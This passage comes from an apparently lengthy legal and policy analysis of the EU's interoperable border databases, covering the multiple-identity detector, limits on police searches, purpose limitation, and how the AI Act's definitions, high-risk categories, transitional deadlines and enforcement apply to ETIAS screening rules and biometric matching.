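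A wrong white link may be harder to discover. If the biometric data match and the names are the same or similar, the system creates a white link without a human check, and the traveller need not be told about it unless an official reviews it. Identical twins with similar names could be at risk where the software compares only faces. If one twin had overstayed, an officer checking the other might see both records. How often this happens will depend partly on how the Commission defines "similar" identity data, which it does by a delegated act that Parliament can block.

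### Frontex's check of the existing records

Before the detector starts, the ETIAS Central Unit at Frontex must look for multiple identities among people already recorded in the EES, VIS, Eurodac and SIS. Article 69 requires it to use only biometric data. It has a year after the detector's tests are completed, and the Commission can extend this by six months up to three times. National offices deal with links to sensitive SIS alerts, such as those on wanted or missing people. The detector cannot start until officials have resolved every yellow link.

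At the hypothetical error rate of one in a billion, comparing 50 million people in one database with 50 million in another would produce 2.5 million false matches. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about 260 people a year, assuming 1,600 working hours per person. Staff would also have to check real cases of people using two names. If ETIAS had launched by then, the Central Unit would also have to verify ETIAS hits within 12 hours, so it would be under pressure to decide quickly.

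The check must include SIS, whose connection to the components is still at an early stage. If eu-LISA finished testing the detector at the end of 2027, for example, Frontex could take until mid-2030 to complete the check if it used every extension. Police and border authorities can already use the portal, the matching service and the repository, within their access rights. The colour system, which distinguishes lawful from unlawful differences in identity, would come years later.

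### Limits on police use

The regulation that Jeroen Lenaers negotiated as LIBE's rapporteur contains several limits that matter for civil liberties. Its text does not record which institution asked for each limit, so it is hard to tell which ones LIBE won and which came from the Commission's draft or the Council's concessions.

Police may search the repository to identify someone only if national law allows it and the person lacks a credible identity document, cannot or will not cooperate, or has given police grounds to doubt the document or the identity. Police must take the biometric data live and begin the procedure in the person's presence. They may not search the repository to identify a child under 12 unless it is in the child's best interests. The result shows identity and passport data but not which database they came from, so an officer should not learn from it that someone has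 applied for asylum.

In cases of terrorism or other serious crime, police can check whether the EES, VIS or ETIAS holds data on a particular person. They need reasonable grounds to believe that the databases will help in a specific case. The first response lists only the databases with a match, and police must then request the full records under each database's own rules. Supervisory authorities must check the logs of these searches at least every six months.

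This two-step procedure keeps police from browsing travel files, but it makes full access the normal next step. After a match, investigators must request the records from at least one database or write down why they did not. A reviewer should therefore check whether the initial search was justified.

Article 5 forbids discriminatory results, and states that allow identity searches must take account of the need to avoid discrimination against non-EU nationals. This is difficult because the repository's records are almost entirely about them. An officer has little reason to search it for someone who seems to be a local citizen, so checks may fall mainly on people who look or sound foreign, including EU citizens from ethnic minorities. Two years after the detector starts, the Commission must examine its effect on non-discrimination. The evaluation of police identity searches comes later, a year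 after eu-LISA's first four-yearly technical report.

Under the data-quality rules, software must reject data below a minimum standard, eu-LISA must report on problems, and states must produce plans to fix them. These checks can catch a blurred fingerprint or an impossible birth date, but they are less likely to catch a clear fingerprint that an official has saved under the wrong name. Once the databases are linked, that mistake can affect decisions elsewhere.

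### Data collected for one purpose and used for another

EU data protection law requires authorities to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to reuse them in incompatible ways. The EDPS raised concerns about ETIAS on this point before the interoperability laws existed. Yang and colleagues describe how legislators have widened the purposes of the databases. Eurodac, for example, began as a tool for handling asylum applications and has also served law enforcement since 2013.

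The regulation's preamble states that the components store no new personal data except the links between records. According to the preamble, the new processing interferes with fundamental rights, but this is justified because the aims of the existing databases depend on identifying people correctly. The Commission's 2025 progress report, *COM(2025)162*, presents the components as a way to streamline searches by national authorities. Parliament's majority had taken a similar view before the proposal, calling in July 2016 for moves towards interoperability and compulsory information sharing, with data protection safeguards.

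This defence works well for the search portal. Officials see only the records they already have a right to see, and replacing six searches with one changes little in principle. The defence is weaker for the repository, because limiting what data the EU collects does not answer an objection about how it uses the data. When police use a visitor's EES fingerprints to identify her on the street, they are using existing data in a new way. The preamble itself calls storage in the repository a "new processing operation".

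There is some evidence that biometric matching finds people whom passport checks miss. Eucrim, a journal on EU criminal law, reports that authorities in Romania recently discovered a person travelling under two identities who had been refused entry several times. But the EES alone seems to have uncovered this person, so the case supports biometric border records more than the linking of separate databases. It is also a single success and doesn't show how many innocent travellers the software stops.

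The 2019 study for Parliament examined the Commission's plan to give ETIAS access to other databases. According to the abstract in Statewatch's *European Parliament Study*, it found that the plan would extend ECRIS-TCN, the criminal-record index, beyond its stated purposes and seriously interfere with privacy. It questioned whether this was necessary, because ECRIS-TCN could overlap with SIS, where a state may already have entered an alert if a conviction is serious enough to keep someone out.

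That argument is strong, though not conclusive. ETIAS applicants must answer questions about past convictions, and the index can help officials find those who lie about a conviction that never led to an alert. The study also found problems with data quality, but described the access rules for the ETIAS Central Unit and National Units as "relatively well balanced". Parliament and the Council went ahead with the connection in 2021.

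The matching service was built for border and migration databases, but it will also support searches of national police files. According to *Roadmap for interoperability*, national police forces should be able to search one another's face databases from mid-2027 through a new EU router linked to the service. The first reply will show only whether a record exists.

Statewatch's *Europe's uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* reports that Frontex, in a document published in March 2026, warned of a growing risk from not having completed the data protection impact assessment for ETIAS. Frontex also blamed the Commission for continuing legal uncertainty, because guidance due in 2024 had not appeared. The Frontex report covers April to September 2025, so the agency may have made progress since. An impact assessment is most useful while engineers can still change the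 design, but much of the surrounding system is now in operation.

A Belgian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Belgium's law implementing ETIAS violates purpose limitation, Statewatch reports. Ligue des droits humains, the Belgian group that also brought the passenger-data case, challenged the law, which defines security risks to include threats to public order and to a state's international relations. A ruling against Belgium could narrow what officials may treat as a security risk in an ETIAS application, but it would not necessarily affect the repository or the matching service, whose legal basis is the 2019 regulations.

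## How the AI Act applies to these systems

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, covers only software that meets its definition of an "AI system", whereas data protection law covers ETIAS whatever software it uses. The Act bans a few uses of AI and classes others as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems and the authorities that use them must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The Act sets no requirements for most other AI systems.

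### Whether the screening rules are AI

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the AI Act, includes the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). Such a system runs on a machine, works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. It may keep learning after launch but does not have to. Recital 12, in the preamble, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

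The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) classify a database search for all customers who bought a certain product as basic data processing rather than AI. An ETIAS indicator that an analyst writes by hand looks much the same. In Marta's case, the software only checks whether her answers fit the indicator's four traits. An official has already decided what counts as a hit, so the software has nothing to infer. The statistics behind the rule, such as an analyst's spreadsheet comparison of overstay rates, probably do not change this, because the Commission also excludes systems that only do descriptive analysis or hypothesis testing.

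The answer changes if machine learning finds the combination. Suppose a clustering program searches EES records and finds that young catering workers from Marta's city overstay unusually often. Frontex might then adopt the same rule and never let the software alter it. But under the 2025 guidelines, inference can happen while developers build a system as well as while officials use it, so a fixed rule can still be AI. Human approval of the rule, or the human review that the Court of Justice required in the passenger-data case, probably wouldn't take it outside the AI Act, because recital 12 exempts only rules that people "solely" define.

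Two identical rules can have a different legal status if an analyst wrote one and a clustering program generated the other, even though both give a traveller the same hit. The reason is that an analyst can normally explain why each trait is in the rule, whereas a clustering program may select traits that nobody can justify.

Some methods are hard to classify under the Act's definition of AI. Logistic regression could easily produce overstay indicators. The Commission puts it outside the definition, but in a passage about mathematical optimisation, which is not how Frontex would use it. The guidelines also count expert systems as AI, including those that apply specialists' knowledge through operations such as "sorting, searching, matching, chaining". A large set of indicators written by border analysts could fit that description. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI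 systems* (2025) criticised the guidelines, then in draft, for magnifying recital 12's contradictions about human-written rules. A simple hand-written indicator is still closer to a database query than to an expert system, but only the Court of Justice can settle the point.

A watchlist search for a passport or phone number is also an ordinary database query. Software that has learned from data which spellings are variants of the same name might count as AI under the Act.

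An example in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) closely resembles ETIAS. It describes an AI system that flags individual applicants for travel permits or visas using trend-based indicators and "screening rules". Because the example presupposes that the system is AI, it does not establish that ETIAS is AI. Where the draft names ETIAS, it discusses AI that authorities might build into it.

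In another example, AI software calculates overstay rates by route and season, and an ordinary rules engine applies the results to named travellers. The rules engine is not AI and the analysis alone is not high-risk, but the Commission would treat the combination as one high-risk system. On this view, the classification of ETIAS depends on how the Central Unit finds its indicators, even if the matching software is simple.

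Neither eu-LISA nor Frontex appears to have published its own classification. In an unpublished report that Karaiskou and Vavoula cite, eu-LISA considered using AI to find risk patterns, the step that would bring ETIAS under the Act. Derave and colleagues discussed ETIAS as a case of AI in 2022, when the Commission's proposed definition was wider and expressly included statistical approaches. Parliament and the Council later narrowed the definition, which weakened the case for treating hand-written indicators as AI.

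### Why AI screening would be high-risk

If the screening rules count as AI, they are fairly easy to classify as high-risk. Point 7(b) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI that public authorities or EU agencies use to assess the risk posed by a person who intends to enter a member state. It mentions security, irregular migration and health, the same three risks that ETIAS is meant to detect.

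Under the draft guidelines, having an official make the final decision does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because human involvement cannot change what the system is for. However, Article 6(3) lets developers exempt systems that perform certain tasks, including narrow procedural and preparatory ones. The AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a Commission guide, gives the example of software that checks whether an ETIAS file is complete without rating the applicant.

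The ETIAS screening rules do not qualify for the main exemption from the AI Act's high-risk class because it excludes any system that profiles people. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, and the ETIAS Regulation has described the screening rules as profiling in that sense since 2018.

High-risk status would address some of the problems with indicators. Under Article 10, developers must examine their data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as when old refusals justify new checks. The Act's 2026 amendment added Article 4a, which lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnic origin when they cannot detect bias in any other way. Frontex would then be allowed to test its indicators for ethnic bias, but it would still have to find data on ethnic origin outside ETIAS.

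Article 26 would also require the authorities to tell Marta that they were using a high-risk AI system to help decide her application. If they refused her on the basis of its output, Article 86 would entitle her to a meaningful explanation of the part it played, unless other EU law already gave her that right. But no outside body would have to approve the screening rules beforehand, because developers of point 7 systems check their own compliance.

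Article 5 of the Act poses a more immediate problem because it bans AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Indicators for overstaying probably fall outside the ban, at least where overstaying is an administrative rather than a criminal matter. A security indicator could come closer to falling under it, since it may flag an applicant as a possible terrorist based on nationality, age, home city and occupation.

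The Commission accepts in the draft guidelines that tools for predicting criminal behaviour at borders may fall under the ban. The customs software it uses as an example falls outside the ban because the software relies on verifiable facts about goods and an importer's past crimes, and a person reviews the result. An ETIAS indicator contains no such facts about the applicant. Frontex could argue that a hit only selects a file for examination, and that a "security risk" under the ETIAS Regulation is broader than crime. This defence may succeed, but Article 5 has applied since February 2025 and gives border databases no extra time, so whether a security indicator is AI could matter as soon as ETIAS opens.

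### Biometric matching

Modern facial recognition is almost certainly AI, because developers train it on large collections of images, and eu-LISA reportedly says that the shared biometric matching service uses AI. The applicable high-risk category is less clear.

Point 1(a) of Annex III covers remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people without their active involvement, typically from a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. An ordinary EES check is probably not remote, because the traveller actively takes part by putting four fingers on a scanner. A camera that identified people as they queued would count as remote identification.

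Point 7(d) has no such condition. It covers AI for detecting, recognising or identifying people in migration, asylum and border control. According to the AI Act Service Desk, this includes live facial recognition that compares camera images with templates in connected databases. The matching service's search for a traveller's other identities also seems to be covered.

Point 1(a) excludes one-to-one comparison whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, while point 7(d) excludes the verification of travel documents. A gate that compares Marta's face with her passport photograph checks her as well as the document, so there is some doubt whether the exception in point 7(d) covers it, although the Commission appears to treat the procedure as verification. If the gate also searches the EES for the same face under another name, it is identifying her, and point 7(d) should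 apply.

The rule that keeps profiling systems in the high-risk class does not cover fingerprint matching, because matching does not predict behaviour. eu-LISA could argue that matching is exempt as a narrow procedural task. The argument looks weak, because a match can delay a traveller at the border and lead to a red link. The AI Act Service Desk rejects the exemption for software that detects people hidden in vehicles, because the software's alerts prompt operational action.

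The Act also restricts live facial recognition by police in publicly accessible places. Under the draft guidelines, an airport's common areas are generally publicly accessible, but its passport-control area is not. The restriction would therefore not cover facial recognition at passport control, which would probably be classed as high-risk.

### From exclusion to postponement

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have left most of these databases outside the Act. Its Article 83 would have exempted AI components of the EU's large migration and justice databases that entered service no later than a year after the Act began to apply, unless a change to a database's own law significantly altered the AI's design or purpose.

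LIBE shared the lead on the AI Act with the internal market committee. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, was LIBE's rapporteur, and Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, was the other committee's. The committees adopted their joint position in May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The plenary endorsed a negotiating position on 14 June, according to European Sources Online.

Parliament replaced the exclusion with a deadline that would have given components already in service when the Act entered into force four years to comply, until August 2028. It also added the category of identifying people at borders, which became point 7(d), and sought to ban emotion recognition in border management. The final law treats it as high-risk instead.

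Rights groups, including Access Now, European Digital Rights and PICUM, which works for undocumented migrants, had campaigned to bring the databases under the Act. They also wanted to ban automated risk assessment and profiling in migration procedures. The Act covers the databases but sets a late deadline for them to comply, and it regulates profiling instead of banning it.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* contains the compromise. AI components that enter service before 2 August 2027 must comply by 31 December 2030. Until then, the Article 5 bans still apply, and the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it evaluates each database or when legislators amend its founding law. Compared with Parliament's position, the final law protects components that start up to three years later and gives them 29 more months.

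SpringLex's *Annex X Union legislative acts on large-scale it systems* (2024) lists SIS first, and also includes VIS, Eurodac, the EES, ETIAS and ECRIS-TCN. The two interoperability regulations come last, as point 7 in DATUREX GmbH's copy (2024).

There is a reasonable case for a transition period. Border posts use SIS and the EES around the clock, and eu-LISA cannot switch off a matching engine while its contractors produce missing documentation. Some contracts also predate the Act. The case is much weaker for ETIAS, because it has no users to disrupt and its developers have known the Act's requirements since 2024.

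### Three possible start dates for an ETIAS component

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744, amended the Act in July 2026, moving the start of the Annex III duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the regulation's recitals, technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late. LIBE again shared the lead on the amendment, with Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group, as its rapporteur.

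The amendment did not change Article 111(1), so the article's cut-off date now falls four months before the high-risk duties begin. The table shows the most natural reading of the combined text for a high-risk AI component of ETIAS, but no court has ruled on the question.

| Component enters service | Provision | Deadline for compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2 August 2027 | Article 111(1) | 31 December 2030 |
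| From 2 August to 1 December 2027 | Article 111(2) | 2 August 2030, or sooner if its design changes significantly |
| From 2 December 2027 | Ordinary rules | From the first day |

A component launched between August and December 2027 would have an earlier deadline than one launched before August. One that started in July 2027 would have until the end of 2030 to comply, while one that started in September would have to comply five months earlier. Under the rules before the amendment, the September component would have had to comply immediately, because the high-risk duties would already have been in force.

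Article 111(2) could also be read more strictly. It excludes "the systems referred to in paragraph 1", which probably means only components that meet the August 2027 cut-off, since otherwise neither paragraph would cover later ones. But the phrase could mean every AI component of an Annex X database, whenever it starts operating. The September component would then have to comply as soon as the duties began in December.

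It is also unclear what counts as entering service. The Act defines "putting into service" as supplying a system for first use for its intended purpose, either to the authority that will use it or for the supplier's own use. Installing the screening software on a test server should not count, because the software is intended to screen real applicants. The Act also covers earlier testing separately. The safest date to use is the start of ETIAS operations, although eu-LISA could argue that it supplied the software when it handed over the finished version for launch, perhaps weeks earlier.

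For a contractor's product, Article 111 also counts the date of "placing on the market", roughly the first commercial supply in the EU. According to a recital in the 2026 amendment, the date for the first unit of a type and model also applies to later identical units for the purposes of Article 111(2). A face-matching product first sold in early 2027 might therefore keep some transitional protection if eu-LISA installed it in 2028. Public authorities would still face the August 2030 deadline.

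The matching service began work in May 2025, so the deadline for its compliance is the end of 2030. ETIAS may still meet the August 2027 cut-off, but another long postponement would make it miss that date. The multiple-identity detector could easily start after December 2027, in which case any new high-risk AI in it would have to comply from the first day.

An early ETIAS launch should not extend Article 111(1)'s protection to AI that Frontex adds later. If ETIAS opened in spring 2027 with hand-written indicators and in 2029 the Central Unit began using machine learning to find indicators, the new AI system would enter service in 2029. The AI component's start date is the better one to use because the Act applies the term "put into service" to AI systems, although the article's loose grammar leaves room to argue that the database's start date counts.

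### Special rules for border authorities

Some of the Act's concessions to police and border authorities are permanent. Developers must normally register high-risk systems in a public EU database, but under Article 49, systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that the public cannot see. A journalist or lawyer therefore could not use the database to find out whether ETIAS contains a high-risk AI system. Keeping the exact indicators secret is easier to defend, because travellers could adjust their answers to avoid a hit, but that is not a reason to keep the system's existence secret.

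The Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities if legislators consider it disproportionate. The rule does not cover ordinary fingerprint checks, so a single officer may assess Marta's false match even without the exception.

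The AI Act's national security exemption covers only AI that authorities use "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. ETIAS screens for overstaying and epidemic risk as well as security risks, so a government could not exempt the whole system by calling it a security tool.

### Who would enforce the Act

Under the Act's definitions, as given by Osborne Clarke, the EDPS supervises AI systems that EU agencies put into service or use. It would therefore oversee eu-LISA's software and Frontex's use of it. Each state must appoint its data protection authority, or another body that meets similar conditions of independence, to supervise its National Unit's use of AI. The 2026 amendment gave the Commission's AI Office new enforcement powers, but the EDPS still supervises the EU agencies' AI systems.

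The division of work could make it hard to tell who is responsible for what. The Act places most design duties on the "provider", which develops a system or has it developed and puts it into service under its own name. The obvious candidate is eu-LISA, which builds ETIAS, but a court might also consider Frontex a provider if its staff used machine learning to create the indicators. The National Units look more like "deployers", the Act's term for those who use a system under their own authority. If a biased indicator led Portugal to refuse Marta, the Portuguese authority could examine how officials used the hit, but it would need the EDPS's help to examine the indicator.

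Fines would put little pressure on the agencies. The EDPS can fine an EU body up to €1.5 million for a banned use of AI and up to €750,000 for other breaches. A company can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a banned use. The EDPS's power to order corrections is likely to matter more, since Frontex could pay a fine more easily than it could ignore an order to withdraw an indicator.

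National equality bodies can also obtain documents that authorities keep under the Act. Since the 2026 amendment, they must go through the supervisory authority, which has to request the documents from the developer or user where necessary. An equality body in Lisbon that suspected ethnic bias in an indicator would probably have to approach the EDPS, and could do so only if the screening rules were AI.
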